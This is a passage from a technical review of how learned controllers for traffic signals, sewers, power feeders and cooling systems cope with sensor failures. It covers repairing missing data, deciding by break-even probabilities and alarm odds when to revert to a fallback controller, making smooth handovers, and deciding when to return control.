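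The fixed plan was a weak baseline because it gave every phase 30 seconds regardless of demand. A properly timed plan would outperform the learned controllers at a lower failure rate. Each result also comes from a single training run, and Al Rafi and colleagues reported the average of each method's five best checkpoints, which favours the mitigation methods. Randomised training covered failure rates of only 10% to 30%, so the 50% test was outside its range, but even at 20% it helped in only 7 of 20 cases.

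These methods were also unusually ill-suited to detector failure. With heavy random noise at the single Bullhead City junction, randomised training cut DQN's travel time from 1,448 seconds to 135. Across all types of sensor damage, reconstruction left the smallest median gap.

Estimation worked best against delay, when a requested phase starts late. Two methods that predict what traffic will be like when the command takes effect removed most of the travel time added by the delay, even though they assumed a delay of 20 seconds and the real one was up to 60. A controller that trained with the delay but made no prediction removed much less. Al Rafi and colleagues conclude that estimating what has changed generally works better than making a controller insensitive to the change.

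### Rebuilding half the detector channels

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) took the estimation approach further in *MDRC*. Their system sits between the sensors and an unchanged controller, and fills in missing readings using a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise from data. The model starts with random noise in place of the missing readings and removes it in steps, guided by the working sensors and recent traffic. The researchers trained it on several cities so that it could adapt to a new one from a small sample.

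The simulations used five traffic data sets from Jinan and Hangzhou, with MaxPressure and two learned controllers. Either the western sensor at every junction failed, which removed 25% of the data, or the western and eastern ones did, which removed 50%. The table shows in how many of the 15 combinations of data set and controller the controller was faster than fixed timing. RobustLight is an earlier diffusion-based method.

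| Repair method | 25% missing | 50% missing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| RobustLight | 15 | 2 |
| MDRC | 15 | 9 |

These results are better than those in *Sim2Signal*, perhaps because MDRC has an easier task. It assumes that a separate monitor has already flagged the fault. Its repair procedure also works only if the missing readings are identified, whereas in *Sim2Signal* a dead detector gave the same reading as an empty lane.

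MDRC still had large failures. On one Jinan data set with half the data missing, travel time was 912 seconds under MaxPressure with repaired readings, compared with 369 under fixed timing. MDRC also did worse than no repair in one test of moving to a new city. With 25% of the data missing, travel time was 552 seconds without repair and 639 with a version of MDRC that had adapted to the new city from 100 samples.

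Li and colleagues also used 3,600 real one-second observations from 12 detector channels at a busy junction in the morning peak. They hid half the channels and rebuilt them from the remaining channels, the four preceding observations and the previous signal phase. The rebuilt data followed the true pattern much more closely than the data with gaps did, and a small sample from the site reduced the error further. But data with gaps are a weak comparison, and a utility would want to know whether MDRC beats a plain average for the time of day.

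A separate hardware test ran four roadside radars, a small roadside computer, a server and a commercial signal controller together for 9.16 hours. The system made a decision in 99.79% of the one-second cycles and never recommended a phase outside the signal plan. Processing takes about 38 milliseconds, including 28 for MDRC, which the researchers timed separately from the long run. The test shows that the equipment can work together fast enough, but it does not measure how well traffic flows when real detectors fail and the signals depend on rebuilt data.

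### Sensor outages at a wastewater plant

The wastewater evidence concerns forecasts, not live control. The learned simulator in *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* lets staff at a plant compare aeration plans before they use one. It reads the last 512 time steps of plant data and predicts the next 1,000, or about 33 hours. The researchers hid some of the most recent readings in 64 test periods from Avedøre and measured how much the forecast error grew:

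- Without the last 60 steps of ammonium data, the error rose by 2.2% for ammonium and 1.6% for nitrate.
- Without the last 180 steps of ammonium and oxygen data, it rose by 5.1% for ammonium.
- Without the last 360 steps of ammonium, nitrate, nitrous oxide and oxygen data, it rose by 9.6% for nitrate, 6.3% for ammonium, 3.6% for nitrous oxide and 2.8% for oxygen.

The percentage increases are small partly because the error is averaged over a 33-hour forecast, and recent readings matter most in the first few hours. The simulator's typical ammonium error was already about 0.8 mg/L, so a 6.3% increase adds only 0.05 mg/L. That accuracy may be enough to rank tomorrow's aeration plans, but a controller that adjusts the blowers every few minutes needs a better estimate of current conditions.

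The simulator's way of handling gaps is also useful for controllers. Each input comes with a flag showing whether the reading is real and the time since the last real one, so the model can learn to give old information less weight. Engineers do not have to fill in the missing values first. The researchers argue that copying the last value forward through long gaps creates "systematic false confidence".

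### Why damaged and repaired data can look healthy

Some performance figures can fail to reflect the harm caused by detector failures. In Al Rafi and colleagues' tests on the seven-junction Ingolstadt network, DQN's average travel time rose from 102 seconds at 5% detector failure to 850 seconds at 70%, and the number of vehicles that finished their trips fell from 2,837 to 808. Yet the recorded average queue was two vehicles in both tests, probably because the benchmark calculated it from the same failed detectors.

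Repair can make the problem harder to spot because it replaces a suspicious zero with a believable number. Suppose the police close the northern road and the detector there correctly reads zero, but the monitor wrongly flags it as dead. The repair model fills in the usual 12 cars per cycle, the controller gives the empty lane a green light, and the log shows normal morning traffic.

Estimates can also mislead the monitor's distance score. For 12 independent inputs on a common scale, the squared distance from the training averages is normally about 12. If six sensors fail and the software fills in their training averages, those six contribute nothing and the expected squared distance drops to 6. The inputs therefore look more like the training data as more sensors fail. Residual tests have a similar weakness, because an estimate is always consistent with the model that produced it.

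### Rules for using estimates

**Label every estimate.** The label should travel with the value to the controller, the operator's screen and the log, and should include:

- a flag that marks the value as estimated;
- the time since the last real reading;
- the likely error, such as plus or minus four cars;
- the sensors or model behind the estimate.

The monitor should exclude labelled values from its distance scores and residual tests, and count them separately. A shield should not use them as independent evidence that a command is safe. Staff should also keep them out of performance reports, and out of training data unless they have checked the effect of including them.

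**Limit their age.** If the error starts at e₀ and grows by up to g a minute, and the controller can tolerate an error of E, the longest safe age is

T = (E − e₀) / g

Suppose a signal controller can tolerate an error of five cars, and the estimate starts within one car of the truth and drifts by up to half a car a minute. The controller can then rely on the estimate for up to eight minutes. Engineers can measure the drift by hiding the readings of a working detector and comparing the estimates with them, as Li and colleagues did with their 12 channels. They should test both rush hour and quiet periods. If a sensor is intermittent, the software should restart the eight-minute limit only after several readings in a row agree with other evidence.

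The simulations suggest provisionally capping the share of estimated inputs at about a quarter. With MDRC, every controller beat fixed timing when 25% of the data was missing, but only 9 of 15 did when 50% was missing. In *Sim2Signal*, both unmodified controllers beat fixed timing on seven of ten networks at 20% failure and on four at 50%. DQN lost at 5% on the single Hangzhou junction, so the cap should be tested at each site against the fallback that would take over there.

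The cap on estimated inputs should apply to each junction or pumping station as well as to the whole network. If a city with 100 junctions estimates 5% of its inputs, five junctions could have no working detectors. Estimates should not replace readings from detectors whose failure alone triggers reversion, such as the one near a railway crossing. A rule for a junction with 12 detectors might allow three estimates, with no more than one on any approach and none older than eight minutes. If the junction exceeds any of these limits, it should revert.

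## Deciding when to revert

A cap on estimated inputs is easy to apply because software can count them, but most of the evidence a monitor receives is less definite. An alarm may be false, and even a real fault may do less harm than switching to a much slower fallback controller. The designer therefore needs a rule for acting on uncertain evidence.

### Safety deadlines and performance

A monitor needs separate rules for reverting to the fallback controller for safety, when the plant is about to leave the recoverable set, and for performance, when the fallback would now give better service.

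The safety rule sets the latest point at which the system must revert to the fallback, such as when the wet well reaches its switching level of 3.45 m. It applies even if every sensor and model appears healthy. Al-Eryani describes a monitor that acts only after the plant has left the recoverable set as "late by construction". Al-Eryani also requires the fallback to have more control authority than the learned controller, because otherwise the fallback cannot undo the learned controller's actions. For instance, a fallback that may run only two of a station's four pumps might be unable to empty a tank that the learned controller has filled.

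Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, show how large a penalty has to be before safety works as a hard limit. They used reinforcement learning to train the switching rule itself, on simulated vehicles. The rule earned one point for each step in which an untrusted controller ran, and paid a penalty if the vehicle reached an unsafe state. With a small penalty, the rule could come out ahead by running the untrusted controller for a long time and crashing at the end. To prevent this, the penalty has to be at least

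penalty = r / (γⁿ (1 − γ))

Here r is the largest reward for one step, n is the number of steps, and γ is again the weight on later rewards. With the paper's settings of γ = 0.995 and 400 steps, the penalty is about 1,500 points. The untrusted controller can earn at most 200 points in total, and the penalty cancels all of them even if the crash comes at the last step.

A utility can use this principle without training its switching rule. The monitor can check the safety deadline first and compare costs only while there is time to spare.

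### The break-even probability

For performance, the question is whether the learned controller's expected cost is now higher than the fallback's. Let H be the learned controller's cost when everything is healthy, D its cost when a fault has damaged its inputs or model, F the fallback's cost, and p the probability of a fault. The expected costs are

keep the learned controller: (1 − p) H + p D

revert: F

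Reverting is cheaper when p is above the break-even value

p* = (F − H) / (D − H)

The numerator is the loss from an unnecessary reversion, and the denominator is the damage the fault does if nobody reverts. If p* is above 1, reverting is never worthwhile. If p* is below 0, the fallback is better even when everything works, and the learned controller should not be running.

This version assumes that the fault doesn't affect the fallback. If it does, the designer needs two fallback costs, F₀ without the fault and F₁ with it:

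p* = (F₀ − H) / [(F₀ − H) + (D − F₁)]

Medical researchers proposed the same rule for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, although doctors have not widely adopted it. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, trace it to Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, who set the threshold probability of disease at 1 / (1 + B/H). B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. If the benefit is four times the harm, the doctor should treat whenever the probability of disease is above 20%.

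Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same outcome twice. If doctors define a disease by the outcome they want to prevent, that outcome enters both the probability and the harm. A traffic monitor could make the same mistake by defining a fault as "queues longer than 30 cars". The operator can already see the queue, so there is no probability to estimate, and the operator should compare how quickly each controller would clear it.

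### A worked example from 2019

In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019) report an early experiment with all the numbers needed to apply the rule. They simulated a junction of four roads with four lanes each, using demand recorded at a real junction between 7 and 11 in the morning. Every 10 seconds, the learned controller chose a phase based on the longest queue in each phase and the time since that phase was last green. Failed detectors reported a queue of zero.

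The healthy learned controller had an average travel time of 202 seconds, compared with 341 under an optimised fixed plan. In the most damaging test, whole groups of detectors failed together, so that the controller lost all its queue data for a phase. Each failure lasted 200 time steps on average, and travel time rose to 437 seconds. The break-even probability is therefore

p* = (341 − 202) / (437 − 202) = 59%

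Rodrigues and Azevedo also trained versions of the controller with neural-network dropout, so that it would learn not to depend on any one input. The table applies the rule to all their failure tests.

| Detector failure | Learned controller | Break-even probability | Learned controller with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single lanes, short failures | 315 s | Never revert | 222 s |
| Single lanes, long failures | 259 s | Never revert | 233 s |
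| Groups, short failures | 355 s | 91% | 286 s |
| Groups, long failures | 437 s | 59% | 281 s |
| One lane, for two hours | 223 s | Never revert | 215 s |
| One group, for two hours | 241 s | Never revert | 234 s |

With dropout, even long group failures left the learned controller at 281 seconds, a minute faster than the fixed plan, so reverting never pays.

These results favor the learned controller because every version in the table was trained with failures. A version trained only on healthy data became very unreliable when detectors failed, so its break-even probability would be lower. Dropout may also help less elsewhere, because training against sensor damage worked unevenly in Al Rafi and colleagues' tests.

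The 437 seconds is also an average over four hours in which detectors failed and recovered. Each group of detectors was out of action about 16% of the time, so if the four groups failed independently, all of them were working for about half the morning. If traffic took 202 seconds during that half, it must have taken roughly 660 seconds when at least one group was down. This lowers the break-even probability to about 30% for a failure happening now, while the 59% figure applies to a decision about a whole morning in which failures come and go. By the same reasoning, the dropout version should revert during a failure only if the monitor's estimated probability of that failure is at least about 90%.

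The average also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 52 seconds. Changing the average by one standard deviation in either direction moves the 59% threshold to 48% or 76%, so a city should not treat its own threshold as exact.

Actuated control took 300 seconds with working detectors. If the learned model has become outdated but the detectors still work, actuated control could take over, and it looks like a better fallback than the fixed plan. Using it would lower the threshold to 42%. A separate test would be needed to measure how long actuated control takes after a detector failure.

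### Costs that change with conditions

The break-even probability is only as accurate as the estimated losses used to calculate it, and those losses change with traffic. When Rodrigues and Azevedo cut demand by 30%, the fixed plan's disadvantage shrank from 139 seconds to 52. A needless reversion therefore does much less harm when traffic is light, although a detector fault probably does less harm then too.

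Road incidents also change how much performance is lost by reverting to the fallback. Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, simulated networks in which two random incidents blocked lanes each hour. They reported results from each learned controller's best stretch of training, which favours the learned controllers.

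| Network | Controller | No incidents | With incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cologne, 3 junctions | Fixed plan | 76 s | 117 s |
| Cologne, 3 junctions | Best learned controller | 88 s | 127 s |
| Ingolstadt, 21 junctions | Fixed plan | 295 s | 309 s |
| Ingolstadt, 21 junctions | Best learned controller | 243 s | 263 s |

On the Cologne roads, the break-even probability is negative, so the city should always use the fixed plan. In Ingolstadt, the learned controller still outperformed the fixed plan during incidents, so an incident alarm alone would not justify reverting. A single threshold for every junction would be wrong in at least one of these cities.

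### From alarms to probabilities

The designer has to convert the monitor's alarms into the probability p. Suppose a fault is present in 1% of periods, and the monitor raises an alarm in 95% of faulty periods and 5% of healthy ones. Out of 10,000 periods, the 100 faulty ones produce 95 alarms and the 9,900 healthy ones produce 495. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are real.

People tend to expect a much higher figure from a detector that is "95% accurate". This mistake, called the base-rate fallacy, comes from ignoring how rare the fault is. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), Stefan Axelsson warned in 2000 that the fallacy undermines computer intrusion detection systems, and the problem persists. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) gives the same warning about software that looks for damage in structures.

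Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability of a fault divided by the probability of no fault:

new odds = old odds × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

The odds of a fault start at 1 to 99, and each alarm multiplies them by 95/5 = 19. One alarm raises them to 19 to 99, a probability of 16%. A second, independent alarm raises them to 361 to 99, or 78%. The threshold for reverting is 59%, so the junction should keep its learned controller after one alarm and revert after two.

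If the second monitor stays silent, the odds of a fault fall by a factor of 19 and the probability returns to 1%. The starting probability also matters. If storms raise the share of faulty periods to 10%, a single alarm raises the probability of a fault to 68%, which is enough to revert.

The 78% depends on the two monitors making mistakes independently. Two monitors that read the same camera may both raise a false alarm when the sun shines into it. The table shows how quickly the second alarm loses value when the monitors share false alarms, assuming the second monitor still detects 95% of real faults.

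| Share of the first monitor's false alarms that the second repeats | Probability of a fault after both alarms |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 78% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 20% | 48% |
| 50% | 27% |

Alarms from both monitors justify reverting at the 59% threshold only if the second monitor repeats no more than about one in eight of the first monitor's false alarms. Engineers can measure this share from logs of normal operation, without waiting for a real fault. They should be equally cautious when one monitor raises an alarm several minutes in a row, because if the first alarm was false, its cause is probably still present.

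### Counting failed detectors or calculating probabilities

Many systems use a simpler rule, such as FHWA's limits on the number of failed detectors. A count and a probability have different strengths.

| | Count of failed detectors | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | An operator can check it by hand | An operator has to trust a calculation |
| Tuning | One limit for each junction | Fault rates, detection rates, false-alarm rates and costs |
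| Testing | A few cases on each side of the limit | Many combinations of alarms and conditions |
| Evidence it can use | Only detectors already marked as failed | Weak or conflicting signs, weather and time of day |

A limit on the number of failed detectors gives every detector the same weight unless the designer adds exceptions. In the 2019 experiment, the learned controller stayed well ahead of the fixed plan during long failures of single lanes but fell far behind it during long failures of whole groups. A limit on the number of phases that have lost detection would therefore suit that junction better.

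The probability rule can use more evidence, but its answer may depend on numbers that nobody knows well. If the false-alarm rate in the earlier example is really 10% instead of 5%, two independent alarms imply a 48% probability of a fault instead of 78%, and the decision changes. Detection rates are even harder to estimate because real faults are rare. Even if a monitor detects 95 of 100 test faults, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 89% to 98%.

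Some designs avoid the calculation by reverting on any alarm. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) proposes such a rule for power, buildings and transport, in which any monitor outside its limits triggers a fallback that engineers have already tested. The rule is easy to understand, but each added monitor makes an unnecessary reversion more likely. Ten independent monitors that each raise a false alarm in 5% of healthy periods would cause a reversion in about 40% of them.

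A practical compromise is to calculate the probabilities in advance and give operators a short list of rules. At the example junction, the list could read "revert after two independent alarms, or after one during a storm". *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) takes a similar approach in computer networks. It searches for situations where a learned controller does worse than standard ones, then turns the comparisons into readable rules for when to trust the controller and when to correct it slightly. Engineers do the difficult analysis before operation and can test each rule separately.

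### Reverting early or late

One reason to revert early is that engineers can predict what a fixed fallback plan will do at eight in the morning, but not what a learned controller will do with damaged inputs. Delay also makes recovery harder, because the queue or water level keeps rising before the fallback takes over.

A predictable controller can still perform poorly. In the 2019 experiment, the fixed plan added more than two minutes to the average trip. Reverting early can also leave the learned controller with little to do. In Zhang's simulated power network, the fallback took control in about three quarters of the test episodes under the more cautious threshold.

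Advocates of later reversion point to the service lost by reverting early. Miller and colleagues describe existing switching rules as overly conservative. In most of their simulated scenarios, their trained switching rule let the untrusted controller run longer than standard methods did, often by more than 50%, and it avoided collisions in all the reported comparisons. But in two of the more complex scenarios, a standard method used the untrusted controller more. A trained switching rule is also another neural network that engineers can't easily inspect, so a utility would have to test two learned components instead of one.

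A needless reversion can also disturb the plant, for example by breaking up a wave of green lights or starting several pumps at once. The break-even rule can include this cost. If the changes to the fallback and back add a total delay of S, and n vehicles pass before the fault clears, the threshold becomes

p* = (F − H + S/n) / (D − H)

Suppose the two changes add 20,000 vehicle-seconds of delay. If 1,000 vehicles pass during the fault, that is 20 seconds per vehicle, and the threshold rises from 59% to 68%. If only 200 pass, it is 100 seconds per vehicle, and the threshold exceeds 100%. The junction should keep using the learned controller during such a short fault unless safety is at stake.

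The reply from the other side is that waiting saves a little most of the time and can cost a great deal when the learned controller really is failing. Lu and Mo (2022), in *Safe and Efficient Switching Mechanism Design for Uncertified Linear Controller*, put both effects into one model. Their system calculates the commands of the learned and fallback controllers at every step. If the commands differ by M or more, the fallback takes over for a fixed number of steps, t. A small M means early reversion and a large M means late reversion. For a linear plant, they proved that

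worst-case cost ≤ a M² + b

where a and b depend on the plant and the fallback. If the learned controller is in fact sound, the extra cost of needless reversions shrinks at least as fast as t^¼ e^(−cM²), once M is large enough.

Doubling M therefore quadruples the part of the worst-case bound that depends on it. But one factor in the performance loss caused by needless reversions falls from e⁻¹ (0.37) to e⁻⁴ (0.02). This large reduction assumes that random disturbances follow a bell curve. For disturbances with more frequent extremes, Lu and Mo could prove only that the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/M, so doubling M halves it. Storms and road accidents produce many extremes, which weakens the case for waiting in drainage and traffic.

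Lu and Mo tested the rule on a simplified simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant. The rule kept the plant under control when the learned controller would have destabilised it, and the performance lost to needless reversions vanished as M increased. However, the plant was stable without any control, so the fallback could do nothing, which is not an option for a sewer in a storm. The rule also depends on accurate readings of the plant's whole state. If a level sensor sticks, both controllers may calculate similar wrong commands, and the difference between them will never reach M.

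Later theory relaxes some of these assumptions. *Safe and Efficient Switching Controller Design for Partially Observed Linear-Gaussian Systems* (2022) extends the analysis to plants whose sensors show only part of the state, and *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) limits the total number of steps the fallback runs. Both papers still assume linear systems, so a utility can use them to understand the trade-off but must set its own thresholds by testing.

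When to revert depends on the harm a missed fault could cause. The monitor should revert early and accept false alarms if a missed fault could flood a street, but it can wait for a second alarm if the only risk is a few minutes of extra delay. *Assured autonomy* (2025) describes a graded response. When a reading first crosses a limit, the system narrows the range of commands the controller may give. If the problem persists, the system reverts to a conservative policy, and if the risk stays high, a person has to approve each action. The thresholds should balance missed detections, false alarms, detection delay and staff workload. At a pumping station with a 10-minute deadline, there is time for only the first two steps.

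### Reverting part of the system

A fault at one junction is seldom a good reason to revert a whole city. By the 2019 figures, reverting a junction that certainly has long group failures saves 96 seconds per trip, while reverting a healthy one adds 139. If the junctions carry equal traffic and do not affect each other, reverting even one healthy neighbour as well adds more delay than reverting the faulty junction saves.

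Neighbouring controllers do affect each other, however, so the designer has to find the smallest group that can revert together safely:

- **Junctions.** A single junction can usually revert alone if its fallback plan keeps the same cycle length as the coordinated junctions around it. If the learned controllers next door trained only with learned neighbours, the designer should test how they respond to a fixed one.
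- **Feeders.** A feeder is a line that carries power from a substation to customers. Its inverters can go back to their local volt-var curves while other feeders stay under learned control. If the fault affects the substation's transformer taps, which set the voltage for every feeder it supplies, all those feeders should revert together.
- **Pump groups.** Pumps that draw from the same wet well should revert together. Otherwise, when the fallback speeds up its pumps, the learned controller may detect the falling level and slow down the others.

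When deciding which sites should revert, the cause of a fault can matter more than its location. If a faulty software update has gone to 40 junctions, all 40 should revert, including those with no alarm yet, whereas if one camera has failed, only its own junction needs to. Simultaneous alarms at several sites suggest a shared cause, so the monitor should check what the sites have in common, such as a data link, power supply or model version.

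Partial reversion also multiplies the number of states engineers have to test. Ten junctions that can each run under either controller have 1,024 possible combinations. Miller and colleagues used one central module to switch controllers for four simulated vehicles following a leader. This lets a single rule take every vehicle into account, but it makes all of them depend on that module. A city could allow only a short list of combinations, such as reverting any single junction, either half of a corridor, or the whole corridor, and move to the next larger option when a fault extends beyond the smaller one.

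Repeated partial reversions may place most of the burden on the same people, particularly when the fallback limits service. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* gives the example of power cuts that rotate between areas, with a fallback that caps how unevenly the cuts are distributed and exempts clinics and lifts. An operator who reverts one feeder at a time should therefore record which customers lose service and for how long.

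## Switching over and switching back

Once the monitor has selected what to revert, the fallback controller has to take over equipment that is already running, such as a pump at 70% speed or a signal halfway through a green phase. A careless switch can jolt the equipment, and restoring the learned controller carelessly can bring back the original fault.

### The handover, step by step

At a pumping station, a safe handover has five steps:

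1. The local controller stops taking commands from the learned controller and holds the last one that passed its safety limits.
2. The fallback controller reads the actual state of the plant, such as the water level and the speed of each pump, and calculates its first command from that.
3. The local controller limits how fast the pumps may change speed.
4. The monitor confirms that the local controller has changed mode and that the pumps are responding, for example by checking the current their motors draw.
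5. The control room display shows what failed, which mode is running and what staff need to do.

The local controller should hold the old command for only a few seconds, because the learned controller may have issued it after the fault began.

Limiting the rate of change also takes time. The wet well's switching level of 3.45 m allows 5 minutes for the pumps to reach full speed. If a rate limit doubled this time to 10 minutes, the switching level would have to drop to 3.20 m.

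### Bumpless transfer

Engineers call a change of controller bumpless if the output doesn't jump. The method in *Finite-time and bumpless transfer control of asynchronously switched systems* (2024) smooths out abrupt changes that could burn out components in an example circuit.

Suppose the fallback controller holds a tank at 2.00 m by setting the pump speed to

u = K e + I

Here u is the speed in percent, e is the height of the water above the target, and K is a fixed gain. I is the integral term, which grows while the water is above the target and shrinks while it is below, so that the controller corrects lasting errors. This is a simple version of the PID controller, the standard type in industry.

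The learned controller hands over with the water at 2.10 m and the pump at 70%. If K is 100% per metre, K e is 10%. With I at zero, the pump would drop from 70% to 10% at once, even though the water is too high. The fallback should instead start with

I = u₀ − K e₀ = 70 − 10 = 60

The first command is then 70%, and the speed changes gradually from there. If I grows by 20 points a minute for each metre of error, the pump speeds up by 2 points in the first minute.

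A fallback that calculates in the background needs the same correction. Suppose the learned controller stores water at 2.50 m for an hour. The idle fallback can't correct its half-metre error, so its integral term, I, grows to 600. If it then took over, it would keep the pump at full speed until long after the level had fallen below the target. The code in *PID Control with Bumpless Transfer*, a set of course notes, prevents this by resetting I at every step so that the idle controller's output matches the command in use. Commercial controllers have related functions. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes one that freezes the integral term when the output reaches its limit.

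Some engineers use "bumpless" to mean a different method. In a question published by ISA, a professional society for automation engineers, one engineer describes plants where the controller sets its target to the present reading. The tank's target would then be 2.10 m until someone reset it. An unattended station should keep its fixed target and adjust I.

Controllers that use several past readings take longer to prepare. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) describes filling the controller's memory with current measurements and the commands actually applied, one sample at a time, before the controller acts. In *H∞ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025), two controllers run in parallel, and the software calculates a starting state for the incoming one at the moment of the switch.

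*Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (2026) cites more than 60 years of industrial experience with smooth switching between PID controllers, but adds that many theoretical questions about stability remain open. A fallback should not start smoothly from the present output when that output is dangerous. If the wet well reaches 3.45 m with the pumps off, the fallback must set them to full speed immediately.

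### Moving between signal plans

A coordinated signal plan sets the cycle length, the split (each phase's share of the cycle) and the offset (when the cycle starts relative to neighbouring junctions). FHWA's *Signal Timing on a Shoestring* describes changes to the cycle length as very disruptive, changes to the offset as relatively benign and changes to the split as generally unnoticed. A fallback plan should therefore keep the corridor's cycle length where possible.

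A signal reaches a new offset by running several slightly longer or shorter cycles. Suppose the fallback plan starts its 90-second cycle 30 seconds later than the current timing, and engineers allow a change of 10 seconds per cycle. The signal runs three 100-second cycles and reaches the fallback plan in five minutes. If the fallback plan starts 60 seconds later, moving 30 seconds earlier is quicker and takes three 80-second cycles. The shorter cycles must still give every phase its minimum green and pedestrians enough time to cross.

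Xu (2017) automates this choice. The method uses the phase timings in the old and new plans to calculate the largest change each cycle can take, then spreads the correction to minimise the sum of the squared offset errors.

Pedestrian calls can disrupt a signal plan after the controller has switched to it. According to *Minimizing Signal Transition Impact at Intersections*, if a side street's green is too short for people to cross the main road, every pedestrian call sends the signal into another transition. A fallback plan that may run for days should therefore include enough crossing time from the start.

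### Preventing rapid switching

If the wet well's monitor switched to the fallback controller at 3.45 m and returned control to the learned controller at any lower level, the two could alternate all night and wear out the pumps. The fallback would pump the water down to 3.44 m, the learned controller would stop the pumps to save electricity, and in a storm the level would be back at 3.45 m within a minute. At a junction where each change of plan takes five minutes, the signals would spend half their time in transition if the controllers swapped every ten minutes.

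The usual remedy is hysteresis, the use of separate thresholds for leaving and returning, as in Wheatman and colleagues' traffic test. If the pumps may start only four times an hour, reversions should be at least 15 minutes apart. The gap between the thresholds should therefore be at least

gap = r T = 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 m

where r is again the fastest rate of rise and T is the shortest acceptable time between reversions. The learned controller gets control back only below 2.70 m. Even with the pumps off in the worst storm, the water then needs 15 minutes to reach 3.45 m again.

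An alarm about a data link or a model has no such level, so the monitor needs a minimum time to stay in fallback mode. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* calculates this time from a model of the plant. The minimum should delay only the return to the learned controller, never a switch to the fallback for safety. If a fault is intermittent, the monitor can lengthen the minimum after each failed return, from 30 minutes to one hour and then two, and after that require a person to approve any return.

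*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) proposes two tests for returning control to the learned controller. The first simulates the learned controller for a number of steps and returns control only if it would not trigger another switch to the fallback controller. The second returns control once the plant is a set distance from the switching boundary. The exact settings mattered little in the paper's case studies, which included a ground rover and an artificial pancreas. Both tests assume that the controllers know the plant's full state, so neither test can establish that a repaired sensor is reliable.

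### Google's cooling systems

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an early industrial system that could hand control back to ordinary rules. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud used data from thousands of sensors to choose cooling settings for several Google data centres. The local control system checked these settings against its own limits before applying them. If the AI violated a safety constraint, the system automatically switched to a neutral state. Operators could also leave AI control at any time, with a smooth transfer to the on-site rules. Gamble and Gao report average energy savings of around 30%, but not how often the system reverted or how well the transfers worked.

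*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later trial of a similar controller at a university and a mixed-use building, run with Trane Technologies, a building-management company. For three months at each site, control alternated daily between the learned controller and Trane's rules, so handovers were routine. The learned controller saved about 9% of energy at one site and 13% at the other.

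The controller automatically handed back control if it broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or found no allowed action, which sometimes happened because the constraints conflicted. Either company could also switch it off, and Trane then had to turn it back on by hand.

Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each handover from their analysis because the previous controller's decisions could still affect the results. A utility should allow a similar settling period before judging a controller that has just taken over.

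*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this evidence as two live field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. It does not count the data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues say their core algorithm is similar to that system's. *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes Meta's work on the same problem, with a focus on airflow.

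### Pausing learning during a fault

Luo and colleagues retrained their controller every day. A controller that keeps learning like this can learn the wrong behavior from a fault. If the northern detector reports zero while 30 cars wait, neglecting that road appears to earn a high reward, because the reward counts only the queues that the detectors report. The controller may keep neglecting the road after the detector is repaired. Learning should therefore stop as soon as the system enters a degraded mode.

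Phan and colleagues retrain the learned controller while the fallback controller runs the plant. The learned controller proposes commands that never reach the plant, a simulation predicts the result of each one, and commands that could take the plant out of the recoverable set receive a large penalty. This is reasonable when the sensors are healthy and a bad command caused the switch to the fallback. After a sensor fault, the simulation would start from the wrong state, and retraining would reinforce the wrong behaviour.

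*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) favors retraining on the fallback's own commands, because that needs no simulation. Luo and colleagues had less success with such data, because the building's fixed rules repeated the same actions so often that the model learned to ignore the effect of its own commands. They eventually trained only on data from the learned controller, although they had about ten times as much from the rules. A utility may therefore lose little by leaving fallback periods out of its training data.

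Faulty data can enter training well before the alarm. If a sensor began to drift ten days before anyone noticed, a controller that retrains daily has trained on its faulty readings ten times. Engineers should restore a version of the controller saved before the earliest likely start of the fault. They should also exclude from training all data recorded between that date and the time the plant settles after the repair, but keep the records for the investigation.

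### Conditions for returning control

A repair can create conditions that are new to the controller. In one of the buildings, a sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor. The learned controller compensated by requesting 47°F to get water at the 45°F limit. If a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, the same request would produce water at 47°F, 2°F above the limit.

The utility should therefore check more than the repair before it returns control:

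- The repaired sensor agrees with an independent source, such as a portable meter.
- The learned controller's stored history contains only good readings. A controller that uses the last hour of data needs an hour of them.
- The controller has completed a period of shadow operation, in which it reads live data but its commands do not reach the plant.
- One site has run normally under learned control before others follow.
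- A control engineer has approved the return if nobody knows the cause, including when a fault disappears by itself.

During shadow operation, engineers can compare the two controllers' commands and count how many of the learned controller's proposals a shield would reject. The period should include the conditions in which the learned controller failed, because engineers would learn little from a quiet night about a fault that appeared in the morning peak.

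Shadow operation can't show how the plant would respond to the learned controller's commands, so the switch back should be gradual. If a bad software update affected 40 junctions, the city could return one junction to learned control for a day, then five, then the rest.

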